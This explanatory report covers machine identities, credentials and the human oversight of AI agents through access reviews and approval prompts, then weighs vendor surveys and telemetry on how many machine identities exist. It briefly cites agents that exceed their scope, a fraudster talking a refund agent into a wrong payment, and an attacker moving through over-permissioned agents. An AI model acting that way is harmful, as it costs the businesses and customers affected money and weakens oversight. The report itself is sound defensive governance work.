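# Machine identities and the human oversight of AI agents

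## What machine identities are and how people review them

A machine identity is an account or other form of identity that software uses to prove what it is when it connects to another system. A backup program that copies files overnight and a website that looks up orders in a customer database each have one. Many writers call these "non-human identities", and Microsoft also counts the identities of devices such as phones and sensors. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of the standards in this area, notes that machine identities now outnumber human ones in company systems. Some belong to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as databases, email and payment systems.

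To keep this access in check, organisations rely on staff to confirm periodically what each account may do and to approve some of an agent's actions in advance. Six government cyber security agencies from five countries warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

### A billing job and its credentials

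A company might bill its customers with a program that runs at 2 a.m. every night. The program reads each customer's usage from a database, calculates the charge, enters it in the accounting system and sends a payment provider a request to collect the money. Nobody is at a keyboard when it runs, so the program needs its own identity.

Every system that the job contacts has to authenticate the request, which means establishing that it comes from the billing job, and authorise it, which means deciding whether the billing job may do what it is asking to do. The job can pass the authentication check and still have no permission to delete a customer's record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the terms apart because each corresponds to a different kind of failure. A thief who copies the job's password has defeated authentication,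 whereas no password check will catch the authorisation mistake of an engineer who lets the job read salaries as well as invoices.

The engineer who writes the job will probably create a service account for it, which is a machine identity set up in a directory or cloud platform so that an application can log in and act. An application that logs in with a service account can access everything the account has permission to access, according to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*. The platform can instead issue a workload identity to the running software, often for only as long as it runs. If the job runs for forty minutes a night inside a container (a self-contained package of software), its identity can be created and removed with the container. SPIFFE is an open framework that uses cryptography to issue such identities. Microsoft uses "workload identity" more broadly, for any identity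 that an administrator assigns to software, including service accounts.

Whichever identity it has, the job must present a credential, the thing that proves the identity. An employee types a password and confirms the login on a phone. Software cannot do the second part, and it has to store its credentials somewhere, as Microsoft's *Securing workload identities* points out. The billing job might use several kinds:

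- An API key is a long string of characters that the payment provider issues and the job sends with each request. It works for anyone who has the string. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards institute, objects that such a key does not prove identity at all and usually opens the whole service.
- An OAuth token comes from a separate authorisation server, under a standard called OAuth. It can carry limited permissions, such as "enter invoices", and it can expire. Most are bearer tokens, so a stolen one works for the thief until it runs out.
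- A certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key. The job proves that it holds the matching private key without sending that key anywhere, so a copy of the certificate alone is useless.

Passwords, API keys and bearer tokens are secrets, meaning that they work for whoever holds them. A short-lived credential expires by itself within minutes or hours, which limits what a thief can do with it. The expiry doesn't reduce the job's own permissions. If the billing job receives a fresh one-hour token every night for ten years, it has standing access for all ten years, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anything is using it.

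### Hiring, moving and leaving

Companies manage employees' accounts through what Google Cloud calls joiner-mover-leaver processes. When an engineer joins, she gets an account. When she moves from billing to another department, an administrator changes the account's permissions, and when she leaves, the company suspends or deletes it. Much of this can run automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes how a protocol called SCIM keeps accounts consistent with the personnel system. The company has to record departures anyway, if only to stop paying salaries, so the security team learns of them from records that other staff have their own reasons to keep.

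The billing job has no personnel record, and its service account belongs to no employee, so the engineer's resignation doesn't affect it. This separation is deliberate, because invoices still have to go out when somebody changes jobs. *Google Cloud Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* (2022), a guide to the automated processes that put new software into service, lists it as an advantage that the process keeps working after its author has left the organisation. But leaving is the one event that reliably ends a person's access, and a service account has no equivalent. Microsoft concedes that it is hard to track when a workload identity is created or when somebody should revoke it.

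A machine identity has something like a departure when the company switches off the application that uses it, such as a billing job. Google Cloud therefore advises administrators to treat a service account as part of the application it serves and to disable both together. This works if each account serves a single application. If a reporting tool has also been using the billing job's account, nobody can tell whether the account is still needed once the job is switched off. The audit log is little help because it shows which account was used but not which application used it. The shared account also has the permissions of both programs, and Google Cloud observes that service accounts tend to gain access over time as developers add functions and forget to revoke the permissions that old ones needed.

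Cleaning up unused accounts later has its own risk. An employee whose account is deleted by mistake will call the help desk the next morning, but a program that runs once a year will fail months later without alerting anyone. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, tells companies to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity where their systems allow it. This rule is sensible for the nightly billing job, but it would disable an account the company still needs if a program uses it only to prepare year-end financial statements. Somebody has to know what an account is for to tell whether it is still needed.

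### When an agent takes over

Now the company replaces the billing job with an AI agent that handles billing disputes. A customer writes that she has paid twice. The agent reads her message, looks up her payments and compares them with her usage. It then issues a refund, asks her for more details or passes the case to a customer service employee.

The old job followed the same steps every night, so an engineer could read its code and list every permission it needed. The agent chooses its steps at run time, partly based on what a stranger has written. Least privilege is the rule that an identity should have only the access its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to apply this rule to agents. It is difficult to apply when nobody can fully predict what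 the task will require, and granting too much access is easier. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a company gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and never checks it again. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, exploits permissions that the system approved long before, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

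An agent's access can also grow while its code stays the same. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. In the billing case, a colleague could cause this by connecting a new tool that issues credit notes. Agents can also start other agents, such as one to search old correspondence and another to check bank records. Microsoft says that an agent may exist for minutes, or that an automated process may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. An annual check would miss most of these agents.

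It matters a good deal whose identity the dispute agent uses. There are three possibilities.

The agent can have its own identity, an approach that Microsoft, NIST and South all favour for agents that work independently. The record of a refund then shows the agent's name, and an administrator can switch the agent off without disturbing anything else. In Microsoft's directory, each agent identity can have an owner, who manages it technically, and a sponsor, who is accountable for its business purpose and decides when to remove it. But one of Microsoft's main activity logs lists agent identities as ordinary applications, so an investigator has to combine it with the sign-in log to find out which entries came from agents.

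The agent can instead use a shared account, such as the billing job's old service account. This is quick because the permissions already exist. But it brings back the trouble with the reporting tool, because an investigator cannot tell from the log which program issued a refund, and a reviewer cannot remove the agent's access without cutting off everything else that uses the account.

Finally, the agent can act through a user's login. A careful customer-service clerk signs in and delegates some of her rights to the agent, whose token names both of them. A less careful one gives the agent her password, or runs it on her own computer while logged in as herself. NIST describes sharing credentials with agents as already common, and South adds that systems often log an agent's action on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had taken it. An agent that depends on the clerk's login loses access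 when she leaves and her account closes, a safeguard the billing job never had. But if it has her password or runs under her login, it can do everything she is allowed to do, and it has no separate entry on anyone's list.

### Reviewing access and approving actions

In an access review, also called certification, a reviewer such as the head of billing receives a list of accounts and their permissions at set intervals and decides whether each account should keep those permissions. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) calls for a review of service accounts at least once a quarter. Microsoft's review tool can repeat a review weekly, monthly, quarterly or annually, and it gives the reviewer recommendations. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the tool applies a default that an administrator chose beforehand: approve, deny, or follow the recommendation. Neither approving nor denying is an attractive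 default for the dispute agent, because approval extends its access without anyone having looked and denial stops the handling of disputes.

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action, as when a clerk decides whether an agent may refund $480 to a particular customer. Permissions mostly cannot be this specific. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth permission can allow an application to send email but does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content. Similarly, permission to issue refunds does not distinguish a refund the customer deserves from one that a fraudster has talked the agent into.

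The head of billing may correctly confirm that the agent needs to issue refunds, but the agent can still issue a wrong one that afternoon. The clerk can refuse that refund, but this doesn't remove the agent's unnecessary access to the salary database. Neither check can replace the other, although both depend on the same four pieces of information.

| | Access review | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
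| Owner | Who answers for this account? | For whom is the agent acting? |
| Purpose | Which task needs it, and does the task still exist? | How does this refund settle the dispute? |
| Scope | Which systems and operations may it use? | Which customer, what amount, from which account? |
| Expiry | When does the access end, or when is the next review? | Does the approval cover this refund only, or later ones too? |

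CIS requires an inventory of service accounts to record each account's owning department, purpose and review date. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing AI identities, adds the date of creation, the permissions granted and the systems connected. Surapani and colleagues would also record which model an agent runs on, which sources it reads, whether it may create sub-agents and when it must ask a person. A reviewer without this information can still record a decision but has little basis for it.

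The workloads also grow differently. Access reviews increase with the number of identities, while permission prompts increase with the number of actions, so a single agent can produce more prompts than a team can handle. If the company reviews 500 service accounts quarterly, its staff make 2,000 decisions a year, however busy the accounts are. One agent that asks permission for 200 refunds each working day produces about 50,000 prompts a year.

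After an incident in which an agent did not behave as its user intended, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. NIST, however, warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, much as attackers wear down their victims by sending login prompts until one is accepted. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and to approve them by reflex. These are informed expectations, and measurements are needed to show how people actually behave.

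Access reviews and approval prompts can fail because there are too many cases to get through, because the person deciding lacks the facts, or because that person has stopped reading. Growth in machine identities may cause the first problem, but the other two can occur even when there are few cases. A company with only fifty service accounts cannot review them properly if nobody knows what they are for, and a clerk may approve the third refund of the morning with as little attention as the three-hundredth. More reviewers or fewer accounts would help when there are too many cases, but would do much less for the other two problems.

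## What surveys say about numbers and governance

The more machine identities a company has, the more access reviews it needs. The main figures on their number come from a yearly survey of cybersecurity decision makers by Vanson Bourne, a market research firm. CyberArk, which sells software for controlling access, sponsored the survey for years. Its *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives a figure of 82 machine identities for every human one, based on 2,600 respondents at organisations with at least 500 employees. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, now publishes the survey. Its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts the ratio at 109 to 1, based on 2,930 decision makers surveyed in March and April 2026.

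Neither "machine identity" nor "human identity" has a stable definition, which makes a ratio of 109 machine identities to each human identity hard to interpret. If each employee counted as one human identity, a company with 1,000 employees would have 109,000 machine identities to manage, but the ratio probably doesn't mean this.

### Three ratios in five editions

CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) reported an earlier ratio of 45 machine identities to each human one, from a survey of 1,750 respondents in twelve countries. The next two editions did not update this figure. Hinton's *Top Six Identity Security Risks Compounding Cyber Debt* (2023) repeated it as the previous year's finding, and the key findings of CyberArk's *Identity Security Threat Landscape Report 2024* (2024) include no ratio. CyberArk's *AI Surge Drives a 40-1 Ratio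 of Machine-to-Human Identities* (2025), a page that introduces an interview from a 2024 conference, still gave 40 to 1 for "some organizations" in February 2025, two months before the company announced 82 to 1.

| Edition | Respondents | Machine identities per human identity | Growth that respondents expected over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,750 | 45 | – |
| 2023 | 2,300 | No new figure | All identities: 2.4 times as many |
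| 2024 | 2,400 | None in the key findings | All identities: 2.4 times as many |
| 2025 | 2,600 | 82 | All identities: twice as many |
| 2026 | 2,930 | 109 | Machine: up 77%. Human: up 56% |

Hinton (2025), in *The Cybersecurity Investment Most Organizations Are Failing to Secure*, described 82:1 as nearly double the ratio of three years earlier, which implies growth of about 22% a year. The rise from 82:1 to 109:1 is 33% in a single year. *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) compares these two ratios directly, without warning that they might measure different things.

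The comparison only works if Vanson Bourne asked the same question both times. Vanson Bourne writes in its short account of the project, *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), that it kept the scope and sample comparable but also chose which questions to "keep, adjust or replace". The 2026 report prints the questions behind its charts but not the one behind the ratio, so outsiders can't tell whether that question stayed the same.

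Some indirect evidence suggests that the questions did change. CyberArk found that 61% of organisations applied the term "privileged user" only to humans in 2024, and 88% did a year later. A change in the question's wording or answer options is a likelier cause than so many companies narrowing their definitions within a year, just as machine identities were becoming a bigger concern. In 2026 respondents chose one description from a list, and the three that mention only people drew 84% in total. If the result of one question in the series can jump by 27 points for reasons unrelated to what companies do, the ratio could also change for such reasons.

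The sample may have shifted as well. The last two editions cover the same twenty countries and territories, but CyberArk described its minimum company size in employees, while Palo Alto Networks sorts companies by revenue. About a quarter of respondents in the Palo Alto Networks edition work at companies with revenue between $10.1 million and $350 million. A small software company that runs everything in the cloud can have far more machine identities per employee than a large manufacturer, so a change in this mix could move the average even if no company changed.

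### Seventy-nine agents for every human

There were 109 machine identities per human in 2026, up from 82 the year before. Of the 109, 79 belonged to AI agents. The other 30 included service accounts, workload identities, keys and certificates.

Unless the 82 already included many agents, the other kinds of identity fell by almost two-thirds in a year when respondents expected identities to double. Nobody has reported companies deleting service accounts on that scale, and 41% of the 2026 respondents cited further cloud adoption, which normally creates more service accounts, as a reason to expect growth. If the old 82 had stayed in place while companies added 79 agents, the ratio would now be 161.

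One explanation is that respondents reclassified identities they already had. Suppose a company uses a program running under a service account to sort customer emails. Its security manager might count a service account in 2025 but an agent in 2026, because the program now calls a language model or the supplier has started to describe it as an agent. For relabelling to explain the whole fall, 52 of the 82 older identities would have had to change category, with 27 new ones bringing the total to 109.

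Security staff blur these categories. For *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that publishes research on cloud security, asked IT and security professionals what counts as an AI identity. Most chose service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots. Oasis, which sells software for managing machine identities, sponsored the survey. Under such a broad definition, a ten-year-old service account can be counted as an AI identity even if nothing about it has changed.

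Relabelling can't explain why there are so many agents, though. The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey in September and October 2025 for Strata, a company that sells identity software, and received 285 responses. In its report, *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents in total. At 79 agents per human, an organisation with two employees would exceed that range, and one with 500 would have 39,500. Most respondents also forecast far fewer than that within a year, with 39% expecting up to 100 agents and another 31% expecting between 101 and 500.

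The two surveys were about half a year apart. Agents spread quickly in that time, but not from dozens per company to dozens per employee. The Alliance attributes some of the variation in its answers to confusion about what an autonomous agent is. One respondent may count each agent the company has approved, while another counts each copy that starts up to do a task. Those two counts can differ enormously, as in Microsoft's example of agents that come and go thousands of times a day.

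The use of an average makes this worse. If nine companies report 20 machine identities per human and a tenth reports 910, the average is 109, though no company is close to that figure. If the tenth company guessed, most of the average comes from that guess. Palo Alto Networks gives no median, which would be 20 in this example. Ratios do seem to vary widely. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that a survey by ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, found ratios of about 100 to 1 at most organisations and 500 to 1 at some. These round numbers look like estimates rather than counts from an inventory.

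Relabelling and guesswork probably both contributed. Moving an identity from "service account" to "agent" would distort the split between agents and other machine identities but leave the total of 109, and so the ratio, unchanged, whereas guesswork makes both the split and the ratio unreliable. The 79 is therefore not usable as a count of agents, and the 109 is at best a rough sign that respondents believe machine identities far outnumber human ones.

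### What grows by 56%?

The 2026 respondents also looked a year ahead. They expected machine identities to grow by 77% and human identities by 56%, as Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports. The new ratio would then be

109 × 1.77 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 124.

A 77% rise in machine identities would therefore increase the ratio by only about 13%. Respondents expected the number of agents to grow by 85%. If the 77% covers only machine identities that are not agents, the ratio would be slightly higher, at about 128. Palo Alto Networks misreported the forecast on its own blog as 77% of organisations expecting growth, rather than 77% growth.

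The 56% figure is the stranger one. Few companies plan to increase their workforce by half in a year, and that cannot be the average plan among 2,930 decision makers in twenty countries and every major industry. Either "human identity" means something other than an employee, or the respondents did not consider the number carefully.

"Human identity" could mean at least two other things. Hinton listed employees, third-party users and customers as human identities in 2023, and a company's customer accounts could well grow by 56%. The term could also mean an account rather than a person. For the 2022 edition, CyberArk asked respondents to estimate how many separately managed applications and accounts each person used, and reported that the average staff member had more than 30 digital identities. If employees sign up for more online services, the number of human identities in this sense can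 grow while the workforce shrinks.

The choice changes the ratio greatly. Take a retailer with 1,000 employees, 99,000 customers who have accounts, and 109,000 machine identities. It has 109 machine identities per employee, but only 1.09 per human identity if customers are included. If it excludes customers but counts 30 accounts for each employee, the ratio is 3.6. All three are valid ratios of machine to human identities. *The 82:1 Problem* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) uses the first meaning, giving 82 machine identities for every "human employee", although CyberArk's survey had compared them with human identities.

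Older forecasts have the same problem. In both 2023 and 2024, respondents expected the total number of identities to grow to 2.4 times its current level within a year. (CyberArk's *AI Tool Use, Employee Churn and Economic Pressures* (2023) calls this "240% growth", which would actually be 3.4 times.) Two such years would multiply the total by 5.8. But the ratio of machine to human identities rose only from 45 to 82, so the total per human identity, including the human one, rose from 46 to 83. The forecasts and the ratios could both be right only if the number of human identities had tripled. It is more likely that the forecasts were much too high.

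For oversight, the useful figure would be the number of machine identities per person able to review them. None of these ratios provides it, because they also count people who do not review service accounts, such as customers and most employees.

### Lists, owners and end dates

Survey respondents can more easily recall whether their company has a policy than how many accounts it has. A security manager may not know how many API keys exist but still know that nobody has written rules for deleting them. The answers about governance therefore deserve more trust than the counts. They also cover the list that an access review depends on, which records each identity's owner, scope and expiry.

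Few organisations keep a complete list of their agents. Only 21% of those in the Strata survey kept a real-time inventory, and more than 16% in the Oasis survey did not track the creation of AI identities at all. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports on a further survey, which the Alliance conducted in January 2026 for Token Security, a seller of software that finds and controls agents. Of the 418 respondents, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, and half of those had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. Since the two shares add up to 150%, at least half of all respondents must belong to both groups.

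This need not be a contradiction, although the Alliance presents it as one. A company that searches thoroughly will find agents that a careless company misses, and may be confident for that reason. The title also overstates the result, since an agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it. The answer does show that the lists had been incomplete, so any access review before the discovery left those agents out, however diligent the reviewer was.

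Ownership is less clear. Baron (2026) analysed 228 responses to a survey, also from January 2026, that the Alliance conducted for Aembit, which sells access controls for agents and other software. When asked who decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28% of respondents named the security team, 21% developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% named the team that specialises in identity, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. Making developers responsible can work well, but the identity team's reviews then depend on developers telling it what they have built.

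The same survey covers whether agents get their own identity or borrow one. Respondents could give several answers, and many companies evidently use more than one approach. The most common answer was an application or workload identity, at 52%, followed by a shared service account, at 43%. Only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. Shared accounts and borrowed logins make it hard to establish afterwards who did what, as the billing example showed.

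Baron found that 68% of respondents could not "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. The Alliance dropped the "very" from the title of its press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which puts respondents who can distinguish them fairly clearly among those who cannot. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, but only 25% agreed strongly. Most companies can probably reconstruct some of what their agents do, with effort, and about a third can probably do it easily.

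74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, 53% "somewhat" and 21% strongly. When asked what determines an agent's access, only 18% said the agent's own permissions, while 23% said the permissions of the person making the request. In the latter case, a senior manager's agent can do more than a clerk's, even if both have the same task.

Companies do least about ending access. In the Token Security survey, 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, which means shutting them down and removing their permissions and credentials. Fewer than a quarter of organisations in the Oasis survey had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. ManageEngine (2026) reports that 12% had comprehensive automation for machine identities from creation to deletion, while the other 88% relied on manual or ad hoc processes. Its survey had 515 respondents in the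 United States and Canada (Help Net Security, *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*). The 12% figure may overstate the problem, because a company that automates creation and deletion but asks a person to confirm each new permission might well be counted among the 88%. Still, although the three surveys had different sponsors and covered different things, a large majority in each lacked a dependable way to end access.

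### Changing credentials

Credential rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, so that any stolen copy of the old one stops working.

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked more than 500 of them about credential rotation in a 2026 survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 92% of organisations fail to rotate machine credentials every 90 days. Greene, the SANS engineer who presented the survey, gives what is probably the same result in another form: 8% of organisations rotate more than 75% of their machine identities' credentials. The 92% seems to be all the other organisations, so it would include a company that rotates 70% of its credentials on time.

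About 59% of organisations rotate fewer than half of their credentials each quarter, and 15% don't know how many they rotate. If these answers belong to the same question, the rest of the 92%, about 18% of organisations, rotate between half and three-quarters. The finding that most organisations rotate fewer than half is still bad, and it is better supported than the 92% figure.

Respondents attributed this to fear of breaking something. When an engineer changes the password of a service account, every program that uses the account needs the new one. If a company does not know which programs those are, changing the password risks breaking them, so leaving it alone is safer for the staff on call at night. Missing lists therefore cause problems beyond access reviews. In Baron's survey, a third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never.

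### Approval by a person

Three of the surveys asked whether a person approves what agents do. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that nearly four in ten organisations in the SANS survey use human approval, and that no safeguard was used by more than 40%. In Baron's survey, 53% said they use human approval or review for sensitive or high-impact actions. Only restrictions set by policy were more common, at 59%. Human involvement was highest in the Token Security survey, at 77%. This combines the 53% who let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier actions with the 24% who involve a person in most tasks.

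These results do not necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. SANS asked about approvals for agent actions in general, Baron asked about sensitive ones, and Token Security's respondents chose the description that best fitted how their agents operate. Respondents can easily agree that people review "higher-risk" actions without having a list of which actions those are. For any particular company in the 77%, this review may mean little more than someone looking at a large payment before it goes out.

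When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the Token Security respondents require a person to approve the action, 24% require a record of it, and only 11% block it automatically. Such an action already breaks a rule that software could enforce, but many companies have a person decide whether the rule should hold.

The survey percentages don't show how well oversight works or how many requests each person handles. The work of a clerk who refuses one bad refund in ten counts as human approval, and so does the work of a clerk who clicks "allow" all day.

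### Executives, practitioners and confidence

Executives have more confidence in these controls than the practitioners who run them do. Palo Alto Networks found that 54% of top executives believed their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of practitioners disagreed.

One percentage counts agreement and the other counts disagreement, so the gap looks larger than it is. If 61% of practitioners disagreed, up to 39% could have agreed, which would be about 15 points below the executives' figure. Nearly half of the executives did not think enforcement was completely effective either. It is also unclear who the practitioners are. Only 1.4% of the sample, about 41 people, work below management level. Another 12.8% are in a "management" category, which in the 2024 edition also included consultants, technical staff and developers. Even if all of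 these count as practitioners, they make up only about 415 of the 2,930 respondents.

ManageEngine's survey found a similar gap, however. In it, 80% of top leaders believed that their organisation tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts (orphaned accounts no longer have an owner), but barely half of practitioners confirmed it. In both surveys, the groups being compared may work at different companies, so neither proves that any particular executive is wrong. But the gap goes the same way in both. A plausible explanation is that executives see a report that the quarterly review is complete, while the engineers who prepared it know which accounts the review left out.

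Organisations are also more confident than their tools justify. Palo Alto Networks reports that in the 2026 survey 91% of respondents thought they could quickly contain a compromised agent, but only 37% of organisations could revoke an agent's credentials and 30% kept tamper-proof logs of what agents did. Some of the 91% may have been thinking of other methods, such as shutting down the machine the agent runs on, which 42% do in Baron's survey. That is a crude solution if the company needs something else on the same machine, and it leaves the credentials valid for anyone who has copied them.

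Executives and senior managers make up 86% of the 2026 sample. This matters for interpreting the ratios because the people best placed to describe a budget or a policy are among the least likely to know how many tokens exist in a cloud account.

### What managers can and cannot report

To give an accurate ratio, a respondent would need an inventory of every machine identity in every directory, cloud platform and application, and a rule for which ones to count. Most companies lack the inventory, so their respondents must guess, recall a number from a supplier's presentation, or repeat last year's widely publicised ratio. In a yearly survey, the sponsor's publicity may therefore influence the next result. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the published method does not rule it out.

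A larger sample doesn't correct for what respondents forget. With 2,930 randomly chosen respondents, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of about two points, compared with six or seven for the 228 in Baron's survey. These margins cover only random sampling error. If every respondent leaves out the service accounts that the company has forgotten, the result will be wrong however many people answer. The Alliance's samples are also probably not random, since it collected the answers online, and people who worry about agents have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them.

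Sponsorship affects the results differently. Aembit, Strata and Token Security each paid for their survey and helped to write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Even SANS, which sells training rather than identity software, thanks sponsors on the page for its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). Sponsors can get a useful result without falsifying anything. They can ask whether agents "often" receive too much access, offer two grades of agreement and add them together. They can also choose which of thirty answers to present as the main finding, and journalists may then exaggerate it further. Infosecurity Magazine's headline gives a 76% increase in machine identities, but SANS had found that 76% of organisations reported an increase of any size.

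Three surveys asked whether organisations had suffered an identity-related breach in the past year. Palo Alto Networks found that 90% had, SANS found 55%, and Sophos, another security company, found 71% among 5,000 respondents, as Security Management (2026) reports. The results differed widely even though the samples were large, the respondents were similar and the event was memorable. Survey estimates of numbers that nobody has counted are unlikely to be more reliable.

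Surveys are more reliable on whether machine identities are growing than on how many there are, which is better counted in the systems that hold them. Three-quarters of organisations told SANS that their machine identities were growing, which they could notice without an inventory. Reports of missing controls also carry some weight because respondents are describing their own work, and most people would rather not admit that they can't shut down an agent. A security manager who wants a bigger budget does gain from a bleak picture, but surveys with different sponsors and questions keep finding the same gaps in inventories, ownership and the removal of old access, so salesmanship probably doesn't explain them all.

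## What counts from running systems show

Some security companies sell software that connects to a customer's directories and cloud accounts, so they can count machine identities directly instead of relying on managers' estimates. Three of them, Veza, Entro and Sysdig, have published ratios based on these counts. The ratios range from 17 to 144 machine identities per human, apart from one widely repeated headline figure of 40,000. The surveys' ratios of 82 and 109 to 1 fall within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence for them.

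Veza, whose software maps who can access what, reported 17 machine identities per human worker in May 2024, based on data from hundreds of organisations. Veza (2025) reported the same ratio in December 2025. The ratio may have stayed level for nineteen months, but Veza may also have reused the old number. The two releases also match on the share of users who lacked multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code on a phone), at 13%, and the share of permissions held by inactive users, at 16.5%. The share of dormant users rose from 14.7% to 38% over the same period, so the data had changed a good deal.

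The 17 to 1 ratio is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Veza's data. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that 2,188 machine identities made up about 0.01% of the total, which implies about 22 million machine identities. It also reports that 78,000 former employees made up 3% of all users, which implies 2.6 million users and a ratio of about 8 to 1. But Veza rounded the 0.01%. If the exact share was as low as 0.005%, there were about 44 million machine identities, and a ratio of 17 to 1 is just possible.

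Entro sells software that finds machine identities and their credentials. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) reports that Entro found 144 machine identities for every human in the first half of 2025, and Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio a year earlier at 92 to 1. If Entro divided all 27 million machine identities by all the humans in its data, there were only about 190,000 humans. Veza's data would then contain a similar number of machine identities but many times more people, and that difference in the number of people would explain most of the gap between Veza's ratio of 17 to 1 and Entro's 144 to 1.

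### The 40,000-to-1 headline

In March 2025, Sysdig (2025), a seller of cloud security software, announced that machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to 1. The data behind this are in Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025), which gives an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation. The ratio is therefore

41,605 ÷ 915 ≈ 45.

Sysdig's report calls the gap between 41,605 service accounts and 915 users a "40,000x difference". The 40,000 probably comes from subtracting the numbers (41,605 − 915 = 40,690) instead of dividing them. At 40,000 to 1, an organisation with 915 users would have 36.6 million service accounts.

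Even the figure of 45 depends on a few unusual customers. One organisation had more than 1.6 million service accounts that nobody had assigned to anything. When Sysdig removed the 11% of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, a ratio of 35 service accounts to each user. If Sysdig changed nothing else, the excluded 11% held almost nine-tenths of all the service accounts.

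The user counts are also flawed. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, records a new user each time someone logs in to another application through Microsoft's directory, so in Sysdig's example an employee with six Office applications counts as seven users. Nearly 15% of organisations showed no users at all, because their staff log in through an outside service that the count doesn't cover. Overcounting users makes the ratio too low and omitting them makes it too high, and nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

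Sysdig also announced that machine identities were 7.5 times riskier than human ones. The figure is the ratio of the 60% of organisations that had at least one risky service account to the 8% that had at least one risky user, so it doesn't compare the risk of individual identities. Sysdig counted a user as risky if they had no multi-factor authentication or their access keys were not changed regularly, and a service account as risky if it had administrator access and nobody rotated its keys.

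Apart from the different definitions, an organisation with thousands of service accounts has far more chances to have a bad one. Suppose every account, human or machine, had the same small probability *p* of being risky. With 152 users, 8% of organisations would have at least one risky user if

1 − (1 − *p*)^152 = 0.08, so *p* ≈ 0.00055.

With the same *p* and 5,330 service accounts, the share of organisations with at least one risky service account would be

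1 − (1 − 0.00055)^5,330 ≈ 0.95.

Sysdig found 60%, well below 95%. On this calculation, a service account is about a third as likely to be risky as a user. That estimate is not reliable either, because risky accounts probably cluster in badly run organisations and the two definitions still differ. Since the same data can support opposite conclusions, the 7.5 figure doesn't show how risky a single account is. A year later, *Cloud security has hit its human limits* (Morin, 2026), Sysdig's summary of its next report, described humans as "still more risky than machine identities". The word "still" seems inconsistent with the previous year's announcement.

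Sysdig (2026) reported that humans made up 2.8% of the identities its customers managed in the cloud. That works out to about 35 machine identities per human (97.2 ÷ 2.8), the same as the previous year's filtered ratio.

| Source | Period or publication date | Machine identities per human |
|---|---|---|
| Veza | May 2024 | 17 |
| Veza | December 2025 | 17, possibly carried over |
| Entro | First half of 2024 | 92 |
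| Entro | First half of 2025 | 144 |
| Sysdig | March 2025, all organisations | 45 |
| Sysdig | March 2025, without outliers | 35 |
| Sysdig | April 2026 | 35 |

### Why the ratios differ

The companies count different things. Sysdig counted service accounts connected to cloud platforms. Veza's definition includes workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates. The nightly billing job has one service account, an API key for the payment provider, an OAuth token for the accounting system and a certificate. It would be one machine identity under Sysdig's definition and at least four under Veza's. Yet Veza has the lowest ratio of the three, so other differences must outweigh this one.

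The ratios differ partly because each company looks in a different place. Sysdig counts accounts in the cloud, where every application needs an account but a typical clerk or salesperson has none. A tool that also covers the company directory counts all the employees, which lowers the ratio of machines to people. Veza's data includes about 10 million accounts in customers' login directories. Comparing the 22 million machine identities with those accounts gives a ratio of about 2 to 1, though some of the 10 million will be duplicates or service accounts.

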